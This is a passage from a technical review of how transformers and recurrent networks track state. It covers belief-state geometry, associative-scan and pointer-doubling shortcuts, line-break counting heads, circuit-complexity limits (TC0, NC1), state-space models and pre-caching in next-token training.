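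A network that applied the same update rule at every step should not fail at a particular length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that, for permutations of five objects, transformers learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length. Mamba, a recurrent design, did so to a lesser extent. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutation tracking as program code that occasionally prints the current state. Recurrent networks capable of tracking states succeeded at this task, but transformers still failed.

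### Shortcuts to automata

Theorists had described such algorithms before anyone found them in trained language models. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) considers finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. It defines a shortcut as a single pass through far fewer than $T$ layers that replaces $T$ steps of such a machine. It proves that shortcuts are widespread and shows that transformers learn them through ordinary training.

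The scan works for every finite automaton because each input acts as a function from old states to new ones, and composing functions is associative, just as combining shuffles is. Some automata allow even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't depend on the length of the input. For example, a network can tell whether a light that started off is now on without following the switch press by press. It can attend equally to all positions to find the share that are presses, multiply by the length to get the number of presses, and check whether that number is odd. Krohn-Rhodes theory, an algebraic method for breaking automata down into simple parts, identifies a large class of automata with such shortcuts.

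With these shortcuts, a transformer can get the answer without keeping a running state, but every position still ends up with the correct state (the order of the cups or the setting of the switch).

### Belief states

The best evidence for a state at every position comes from tasks in which the model can't be certain what the state is. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token with each move.

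One of their examples repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit". An observer who joins partway through gives each of the three places in the pattern a 1/3 probability of being next. Suppose the first token the observer sees is 1. It could be the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The observer now gives "random bit next" a probability of 2/3 and "0 next" a probability of 1/3. If a 0 follows, "0 next" and "1 next" become equally likely. If a 1 comes after that, the observer knows that a random bit is next.

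This list of probabilities is the belief state, the best possible summary of the past for predicting the future. If $\eta$ is the current belief, as a row of probabilities, and the entries of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ are the probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. A belief contains more than a prediction of the next token. Both at the start and after "1, 0", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "1, 0", however, a 1 would remove all doubt, while at the start it would not.

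Beliefs about three hidden states correspond to points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The possible beliefs for Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the triangle. The map reproduced the fractal from last-layer activations, including those they had not used to fit it. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the points collapsed to the centre, so a linear map can't produce the shape from arbitrary activations.

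A second process emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variance in the distances between the network's representations of them, while the next-token predictions explained only 31 per cent. The whole layout was present in all the layers together but not in any single layer, probably because the network no longer needs to distinguish beliefs with the same next-token prediction once it prepares its output.

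*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that distances between beliefs are meaningful because contexts that lead to nearby belief vectors must also lead to similar predictions about the future.

The update formula is recurrent, but Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether a network that represents beliefs applies it token by token.

### How attention builds a belief

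Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 arrives at its beliefs. It can't be updating them one token at a time, because one layer has only one attention step. The attention head instead adds up a separate correction from each token:

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

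Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each term is how much the probability should change if $z_s$ were the only token the network had seen. The value vectors of the three tokens point towards the three corners of the triangle, and the attention weights depend almost entirely on distance.

In one of their settings, a single token raises the probability of the hidden state that favours it from 0.33 to 0.60, and a token's effect shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step back. After two such tokens, adding their effects gives 0.60 + 0.27 × 0.55 = 0.75, close to the correct 0.73. After ten, it gives 0.92, but the correct value is 0.82. The result is too high because each token's effect is added without accounting for earlier tokens that already pointed to the same state.

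The activations after the attention step match this sum and form a different fractal from the one formed by the true beliefs. The feed-forward block then reshapes this fractal into the correct one, working on each position separately. The network therefore represents an accurate belief at every position without passing beliefs between positions.

The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when the hidden state tends to change at every step. A token is then evidence for a state at one moment and against it at the next, so the corrections have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. A single-head network did learn an incomplete layout in this case, and adding a second head with opposite value vectors fixed it. The evidence covers one family of processes, and the match with the sum gets worse when tokens reveal the hidden state more clearly.

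*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares a transformer with Mamba, a recurrent model that carries a state from token to token. Both predicted the output of a hidden Markov model with average errors below 0.05 bits, and in both, the beliefs lay around the corners of the same geometric shape. This arrangement therefore can't be used to tell whether a network updates its state or rebuilds it.

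### Belief states in large language models

Large models can learn a hidden Markov model from the prompt alone. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 such processes, chosen because the models can learn to predict them. In the best layer for each combination of model and process, linear probes predicted the beliefs about the hidden state with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Probes also scored well on sequences with little or no memory, so part of this success is weak evidence about the model, but for most of the processes they scored higher on the real sequences.

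The researchers then replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one. When they did this in the top third of the layers, the models predicted what the new belief implied about as accurately as the unmodified models predicted the real sequence. When they did it in roughly the lowest third, later layers erased the prediction implied by the new belief and restored the original one, except in the Gemma models. This would be expected if the later layers recompute the belief from the tokens.

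Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. When the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, probes could read the belief in the first three layers. But replacing the whole vector at the final position in those layers did not shift the prediction to match the new belief. The patch left earlier positions unchanged, so later layers could still gather the original evidence from them.

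Dai and colleagues conclude that the models don't carry out optimal step-by-step inference. Of the algorithms they compared, a weighted combination of the last few tokens had the internal values that influenced predictions most consistently. They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single process, and its output weights came close to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens.

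Balcells and colleagues describe their results as approximately optimal inference, but their measurements are also compatible with a short window. In each family of processes, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees only the last three to five tokens. A belief based on a few recent tokens can come close to the optimal one because older tokens usually matter less. Balcells and colleagues also found signs that the activations contain more accurate information than the output uses, so the models may represent more than the short window suggests.

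It is less clear whether models form such beliefs about ordinary text. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B without specifying the hidden states in advance and found 13 candidate structures. Only a few predicted more than their individual features did, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

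Predicting line breaks in real text is a clearer case. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model continuing one has to predict where the next break comes. This requires the number of characters since the last break, but the model receives only tokens. The obvious method is to keep a running count and add the length of each new token.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count. After the first two layers, a linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The count lies along a curve that twists through about six dimensions of the residual stream, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the vectors very long. Moving the activations to the point on the curve for another count changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses this representation. The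 representation also doesn't require the directions of number words, which fits the earlier finding that swapping number words in Sonnet 4.5 did not change its line breaks.

Two layers can't keep a count by adding one token at a time, because they allow only two attention steps and a line of 150 characters has nearly 40 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that several heads estimate the count together, each using the last line break as an attention sink. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the break. It then spreads its attention over the tokens within its range.

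The amount of attention on the line break roughly indicates how many tokens have passed, and the head converts this to characters at about four per token. For example, a head might attend only to the break for the first eight tokens and then spread its attention over up to 16 tokens. Near the start of the line, it writes an estimate of about 8 × 4 = 32 characters. Once the break is out of range, the line must be at least 24 tokens long, so it writes about 24 × 4 = 96. It also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

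One such head gives a crude estimate of the count, but the heads switch at different distances, so their outputs add up to a finer one. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Adding the second-layer heads, which also use the first layer's estimate, brings the total to 11 heads and raises the $R^2$ to 0.97. The remaining error is typically about five characters.

Other heads then compare the count with the line width, which the model stores at the previous line break. Their query and key matrices rotate the two curves so that a count matches a width slightly larger than itself. These heads therefore attend strongly to the break when the line is nearly full. As in a lookback, the current position fetches a stored value by matching, but here the strength of the match itself indicates that the line is nearly full.

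The researchers used this mechanism to distort the model's estimate of line length. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place from which a line might start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Across 180 inserted pairs of characters, those that drew more attention from these heads generally disrupted the prediction more. The model's estimate of line length therefore depends on which marker these heads attend to.

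### Whether the findings conflict

Probes show that a belief, a count or an order of cups can be present at every position. The patching experiments on shuffles, the attention weights in the Mess3 networks and the counting heads in Haiku provide evidence that each position assembles this state from earlier tokens or from blocks of them. The two sets of findings don't conflict, because a state can be present at every position without having been passed from one position to the next.

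Updating and rebuilding still differ only in degree. In an associative scan, positions use partial results from other positions, through a chain much shorter than the sequence. A transformer could also make a few true updates, one per layer. A story in which a key changes hands three times would need only three updates, and the experiments with 100 shuffles can't show whether a model would track the key this way.

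Rebuilding also allows different positions to interpret the same text differently. Mozer and colleagues discuss the word "bank" in a story about a man with a fishing pole. In Gemma 2 9B, the lower layers leave such a word ambiguous, and only higher layers resolve it to mean a river bank. The lower layers at later tokens don't have access to that result, so they start again from the ambiguous representation. If the next question is about a cash machine, the model may treat the same bank as a financial one without detecting the change.

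## What direct access to all earlier positions allows and what it costs

A transformer can rebuild a state at each position because the key-value cache keeps every earlier token available. A recurrent network keeps only a fixed-size running state, and it has to select what to store there before later tokens determine what is needed. But a transformer has to complete look-ups that depend on one another within a fixed number of layers. Theorists have formalised both limits in theorems, some of which depend on an unproved conjecture.

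### Copying and the size of the state

To repeat a random string, a model needs information about every token in it. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on this task for every model with a fixed-size state, including recurrent networks and newer designs such as Mamba.

Suppose the state can take $|S|$ different values, and the string has $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$. Once the network has read the string, everything it writes depends only on its state. Each state leads to one output, so the network can copy at most $|S|$ of the $D^L$ possible strings. If all strings are equally likely, then

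$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

A 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, but there are 456,976 four-letter strings, so a network with this state can copy at most 0.2 per cent of them. The proof does not depend on any unproven conjecture, and it holds for any number of weights. For states of realistic size, the limit applies only to long texts. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each could store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

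Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer that copies much as an induction head does, but matches the last $n$ tokens instead of one. Copying can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice, which has a probability below $L^2/D^n$ in a random string. For 300 letters and $n = 5$, that is less than 0.8 per cent. The counting argument still applies to this transformer, whose cache grows with the text and stores roughly as much as any copying model must.

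The researchers then trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. In another test, models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens had to copy longer ones. The accuracy of Mamba and of an LSTM, an older recurrent design, fell to zero almost immediately. A transformer with the position encoding from the construction stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens, but one with rotary encodings did much worse. When the researchers planted repeated runs of tokens in the strings, accuracy held for runs of up to four tokens but fell for longer ones, so the trained network seems to match on about five tokens.

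The gap also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. When the list had at least 70 entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although Mamba models are slightly better at predicting text. The smallest Pythia was also far better than the largest Mamba at copying passages from the web. The counting argument can't explain this failure, because the large Mamba models had enough bits in their state to store the passages, but training apparently didn't teach them to use it that way.

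The order of question and text matters too. In one task, the models had to find a given run of tokens in a string and output what came next. When the run was given after the string, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it was given first, they handled longer strings perfectly and did better than transformers using either of two common position encodings. A recurrent network that already has the question can ignore text that is irrelevant to it.

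### Following a chain of pointers

Retrieving a phone number takes one look-up, but Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied chains in which each look-up depends on the one before. Their task repeats the step that an induction head performs. In the string "baebcabebdea", the "a" before the final "a" is followed by "b", which is the answer after one hop. The nearest "b" before that one is followed by "c", which is the answer after two hops.

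The obvious method for $k$ hops takes $k$ look-ups in succession and so at least $k$ layers. Sanford and colleagues proved outright that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough. If $p_j(i)$ is the position that $j$ hops from position $i$ lead to, then

$$p_{2j}(i) = p_j\big(p_j(i)\big).$$

The early layers find the one-hop pointer at every position at once. In the next layer, each position reads the pointer stored at the position it points to, which gives it a two-hop pointer. The layer after that gives four hops, and the next gives eight. Sixteen hops take six layers in total. As in the associative scan, the method works because every position has followed part of its own chain before any other position needs the result. The steps still happen in layer order, but each one doubles the distance followed along the chain instead of adding one hop.

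Transformers also learned this in training. Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops. Six layers were enough for 16 hops, five for 8 and four for 4, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the construction.

Recurrent networks can't take this shortcut. Sanford and colleagues proved unconditionally that a recurrent network needs either at least $k$ layers to follow $k$ hops or a state whose size grows in proportion to $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the length of the text. The result also covers Mamba, which runs as a recurrent network when it generates text. But the bound is weak for all but very long texts, because with ten hops it divides the length by a million.

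If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true, a transformer of limited width cannot follow long chains with far fewer layers. The conjecture is that when many computers each store a small part of a graph and exchange messages in rounds, they need a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$. Sanford and colleagues showed that such computers can simulate a transformer of limited width in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, so a much shallower transformer for long chains would refute the conjecture.

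Doubling also requires each position to have access to the information it needs for its part of the chain. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, used a task that doesn't meet this condition. The prompt lists $L$ functions as tables and ends with a query. Each step applies one function to the previous result and a further piece of the query. The causal mask prevents the table positions from attending to the query, so they can't combine steps in advance.

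Chen and colleagues proved outright that a decoder with $L$ layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt's length, while one with $L+1$ layers can do the task with a very small width. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had used a related communication argument to show that a single attention layer fails to compose two functions. An encoder, whose positions can read in both directions, needs a number of layers proportional to only $\log L$. Causal masking can therefore increase the number of layers or the width needed for tasks in which the query comes last.

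This is a difference in principle, and the theorem doesn't cover any practical model. It applies only if the product of the number of heads, the size of each head and the bits per number is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $n$ is the length of the prompt. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06.

### Fixed depth, TC0 and NC1

Broader limits come from comparing transformers with circuits, in which bits pass through successive logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of steps it takes when gates work in parallel. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. These gates can count, so a gate can, for example, output 1 if at least ten of its inputs are 1. NC1 is the class that circuits can solve with gates of at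 most two inputs if the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, which allows a few more steps each time the input doubles in length.

Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. When Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) published *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, researchers widely believed that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody had proved it. Many of the limits on transformers depend on this conjecture, written TC0 ≠ NC1.

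Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Their proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. TC0 still includes some useful kinds of state tracking, such as working out whether a light is on after a series of switch presses.

Tracking the order of five shuffled cups is NC1-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it for sequences of every length. The same holds for evaluating logical formulas and for following a chess game from a list of start and target squares. With four or fewer cups, the shuffles can be broken down into simpler operations that a fixed number of layers can handle.

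Conjectures of this kind can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog. The new algorithm's running time grows roughly like $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, according to Aaronson (2026). Any bound on neural networks that assumed the hypothesis has lost that support. The results on copying, pointers and shuffles don't assume it. The refutation concerns total running time, so it doesn't settle TC0 ≠ NC1 or the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which concern the number of parallel steps.

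### What a little more depth adds

The circuit argument applies when the number of layers stays fixed while the text grows without limit. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved outright that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length can simulate any finite automaton, including one that tracks five cups.

The method is an associative scan. An earlier proof required different weights for each input length and left out the residual connections. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights and run the same block of layers more times for longer inputs. Every pass adds to the same residual stream, where old values would interfere with new ones, so the construction erases intermediate results by adding their negatives. Later heads did much the same in the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied.

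If the weights can differ for each sequence length, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough for $n$ tokens. By this formula, a 32-layer model could track the cups through 64 shuffles, a model with DeepSeek V3's 61 layers through 16,384, and an 80-layer model through 262,144. Large models could therefore track long sequences despite their fixed depth, if they learn an efficient algorithm.

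Merrill and Sabharwal proved a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Their construction could let a 32-layer transformer do this for networks of up to 128 points, but it needs some heads without a causal mask and about 2.1 million blank tokens.

To find out whether training produces networks this efficient, they trained transformers on 100 million sequences of even shuffles of five objects. For each size, they took the best of several runs and recorded the length up to which it was at least 95 per cent accurate. The results fit two formulas, where $d$ is the number of layers and $w$ the width:

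$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8, \qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7.$$

The first formula is for networks with a width of 512, and the second is for networks with six layers. In the first, doubling the number of shuffles takes about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. It gives about 23 shuffles for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. In the second, doubling the width adds only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 500 trillion to reach 310 shuffles. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which only covers widths up to 1,024, but it fits the theory. A transformer with fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the text's length, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, width is a very inefficient substitute for depth on this task.

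Logarithmic depth also has limits. For example, it isn't enough to compute the output of an arbitrary circuit unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a very fast parallel solution. Most theorists doubt that every such problem does, but no one has proved it.

### What written reasoning adds

Each written token re-enters the network at the lowest layer and so adds another pass through all the layers. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs of how much this helps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes $T$ tokens can simulate a circuit with $T$ gates, or a general-purpose computer running for a number of steps proportional to $T$. If it can write enough tokens, it can therefore carry out any polynomial-time algorithm.

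These constructions are unconditional, but the proof that the same transformer couldn't solve the problems without writing intermediate steps relies on a conjecture. Chen and colleagues did not need the conjecture for their function-composition task. One layer can solve it with $L$ written steps, whereas $L$ layers without written steps need a far greater width.

Writing a few tokens adds little in theory. A fixed-depth transformer still can't solve problems outside TC0 if the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, although the same number of extra layers would be enough to track five cups. A model that writes its steps can also lose the benefit of parallel look-ups. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least $k$ tokens to follow $k$ pointers, unless it is very wide, while a deeper one can follow them in about $\log_2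 k$ layers without writing any. They left open how deeper models that also write their steps would compare.

### One task solved in three ways

Depth, state size and written tokens are easiest to compare on one task. Yehudai and colleagues chose questions that form a tree, such as (6 + 2) × (4 − 5), where the sum and the difference must be computed before the product. In their formal version, every node of the tree has a vector. From the bottom up, each node above the lowest level takes the answer of the child that best matches its vector. Logical formulas are a special case, so the task is at least as hard as any problem in NC1.

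The table shows what each design needs for a tree with $n$ nodes and a depth of about $\log n$.

| Design | What is enough | Time with unlimited processors | Basis for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep transformer | About $\log n$ layers | Proportional to $\log n$ | More than a fixed number of layers, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Recurrent network | A state proportional to $\log n$ in the best input order, or to $n$ in the worst | Proportional to $n$ | Proved outright for both orders |
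| Two-layer transformer with written reasoning | $n$ written tokens | Proportional to $n$ | More than about $\log n$ tokens, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

For a balanced tree with 1,023 nodes, a transformer needs about ten layers, a recurrent network needs a state that holds about ten saved results, and written reasoning needs 1,023 tokens. The transformer solves all the sub-questions on one level of the tree in a single layer. The recurrent network does the least total work if the order is good, and written reasoning lets a small network handle trees of any depth.

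The recurrent network keeps intermediate results on a stack. It reads (2 + 3) × 6 as "2 3 + 6 ×", stores 2 and 3, replaces them with 5, stores 6, and then replaces 5 and 6 with 30. Processing the branch that needs more storage first reduces the number of results it has to hold at once. In the worst order, it has to keep essentially the whole first half of the input in its state, because the values needed to simplify that half come later.

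Yehudai and colleagues don't know whether written reasoning needs all $n$ tokens. Their comparison also makes the task easier than it would be with ordinary text, because the transformers receive the shape of the tree along with each token. A model that reads a formula from left to right would first have to work out which parts belong together.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba keep a running state, but they train faster than ordinary recurrent networks because their update is linear:

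$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at position $i$, $h_i$ is the state, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Because no nonlinear function comes between the updates, the state can be expanded into a sum over all earlier inputs and calculated in parallel.

This speed limits what the layers can compute. Merrill and colleagues proved that a fixed number of these layers can't solve problems outside TC0 if $A_i$ is the same at every step, as in the earlier design S4, or diagonal, as in Mamba. If TC0 ≠ NC1, these models also can't track five cups through sequences of every length, which is why the paper calls their state an illusion. In experiments, neither these models nor transformers learned the task for long sequences with a fixed number of layers, but a simple recurrent network learned it with one.

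The product of diagonal matrices is the same in any order, so it can't capture how the result of two shuffles can depend on which comes first. When Merrill and colleagues let the input determine a full matrix, the model learned the task with one layer and could still be trained in parallel.

*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) builds on this idea by adding reflections that depend on the input, so that a single block can track operations whose order matters. A reflection can swap two coordinates of the state, just as a shuffle swaps two cups. The 2024 limit therefore applies to particular update rules, not to every linear recurrent model.

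Recurrent models also do better on some simpler tasks. Jelassi and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs easily tracked one small variable over long sequences, while transformers failed on inputs unlike those in training. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) concluded in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that state-space models and transformers have overlapping but distinct strengths.

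### A plan held in a recurrent state

In the box-pushing game Sokoban, a player has to plan many moves ahead, because a box in the wrong place can block the way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a recurrent network plays it. The network is convolutional, so its state consists of grids that match the board. Each grid is called a channel, which here does not mean a coordinate or direction in the residual stream.

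Some of these channels represent future moves in particular directions. The connections between them encode how each move changes a position. At every update, these connections extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take its place. The network learned this by playing, without anyone programming it to search.

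The plan is a running state, since each update starts from the unfinished plan left by the previous one. The state's fixed size is less of a problem here than in copying, because the board also has a fixed size. A transformer could hold a similar plan across its token positions, but each revision would require at least one more layer, as each step up the tree did in the small transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues. The recurrent network can reuse the same connections for as many updates as it gets.

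### From possible to learned

The theorems concern what a network could compute with some choice of weights, but training may not find those weights. Three layers are enough for two hops in the pointer construction, yet the 8-billion-parameter models in *Physics of Language Models* failed to chain two look-ups about birth years, even with every fact in the prompt. Similarly, Mamba failed to copy passages that would fit into its state. The experiments on pointers and shuffles match the theory much better, but those networks were trained directly on the task.

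Most of the lower bounds show only that a transformer can't be correct on every input, although the one for copying applies to the average error on random strings. A transformer that can't track all possible shuffles may still be right about nearly all the stories people write, in which few objects change hands and the text often repeats where they are. The theorems also don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. For a fixed-depth transformer tracking five cups, they imply only that such a length exists if TC0 ≠ NC1.

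Many of the constructions also use idealised attention that puts all its weight on the best match, and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. A trained model with softmax attention may need more layers for the same job or use another method. A depth formula can therefore rule an algorithm in or out for a given model, but researchers still need probes and patching to find the pointers or partial products that the model stores.

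## Whether a position prepares results for later tokens

At "webs" in the spider prompt, the model has to predict "is", and knowing the animal hardly helps. If the model identifies the spider there, the result becomes useful only at the next position, where it has to produce "8". Models seem to do something similar when they retrieve facts about a subject at its name, before the text shows which facts are needed. Training scores each position on its own next token, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to do this work in advance.

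### Two paths for the training signal

During training, the network computes a loss at every position, which measures how badly it predicted the next token. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each weight. All positions share the same weights $\theta$, but it helps to imagine a separate copy $\theta_i$ at each position $i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $L$ is the sum of these losses, then

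$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i \Big( \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j \Big).$$

The first term improves position $i$'s prediction of its own next token. The second term reaches position $i$ through attention, because later positions use its keys and values. An error in predicting "8" at "is" can therefore change what the network learns to compute at "webs".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why earlier positions contain information that is useful for predicting later tokens. Under pre-caching, a position computes something for later positions that does not help its own prediction. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help a position with its own prediction happen to help later positions too.

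To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained models "myopically", blocking the gradient from each position's loss to the activations it reads from earlier positions. A myopic model can still use those activations, but it can't learn to compute something at one position because it helps a later one. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. A large gap suggests pre-caching, while a small one means that the model does nearly as well with breadcrumbs alone.

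### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task on which pre-caching should help. At each position $n$, a network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n .$$

If the switch is off, the network only repeats the number at the current position, and if it is on, the network must add up $\sin(10x)$ for the ten previous numbers. The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is therefore never useful for the output at position $n$. But if every position computes its own sine in the first layer, attention in the second layer only has to add them up. Without this preparation, the second layer has to fetch ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

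Two-layer transformers with ordinary training learned the task well, with losses between 0.003 and 0.096 depending on $p$. Those with myopic training had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26. In the ordinary networks, linear probes could read each position's own sine after the first layer. The probes can't have computed the sine from $x_n$, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. When $p$ is 0.01, there is a 90 per cent chance ($0.99^{10}$) that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine, yet the network still learned to compute it in advance.

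### The myopia gap in language models

This shows that ordinary training can produce pre-caching, but it may be less useful for predicting natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, reading the earlier activations of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
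| Without information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model's loss is 0.12 higher than the ordinary model's. Information from earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 94 per cent of that benefit from breadcrumbs alone. The myopic model does slightly better at the start of a text, where there is little earlier context to use, and worse after that.

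A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model might still devote much of its capacity to it. The third row tests this with a second network that reads the ordinary model's earlier activations and only has to predict the next token. If preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model much worse at predicting the next one, the second network's loss should be much lower, but it is only 0.02 lower.

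Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters in both ways. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain more in small language models and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale. But the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training, so the gap may partly measure how well they adapt to the new rule. Sequences of 64 tokens also give the models little opportunity to prepare results that become useful much later.

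### Features that come from shared weights

A position can also compute something useless for its own prediction without any training signal from later positions that read it. Because all positions use the same weights, a computation that helps with predictions at some positions also runs at the others. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this circuit sharing. For any site, the paper splits the training gradient exactly into a direct part from the site's own next token, a pre-cached part from later tokens that depend on the site, and a shared part that doesn't pass through the site.

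One of their tasks starts with random tokens, followed by the tokens that most often came after "A" in that random sequence. The natural solution resembles an induction head, in which one layer marks the positions that come after an "A" and the next layer looks them up. The mark doesn't help predict the random tokens, and myopic networks failed to learn the task. In ordinary text, the previous token usually helps predict the next one, so recording it helps even a myopic model. This may be part of why GPT-2 lost so little performance under myopic training.

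Rofin and colleagues also studied a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal, and probes recover the state of those squares less accurately than that of the others. The researchers retrained the network and added up how much each part of the gradient contributed to representing the squares.

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
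|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. As expected, pre-caching makes a clear contribution only to squares that don't matter yet, but shared weights seem to contribute more even there. A value that is useless now may therefore be a by-product rather than preparation for later tokens, as Darade and Thorat suggested for the unused quotient in their base-digit networks.

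### Whether prediction and preparation compete

Predicting the next token might interfere with supplying information to other positions, and vice versa, when one position does both. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by inserting an extra token after every input token. The extra token makes the prediction, and later positions can access it only within a window of 64 tokens. The input token only supplies information to other positions.

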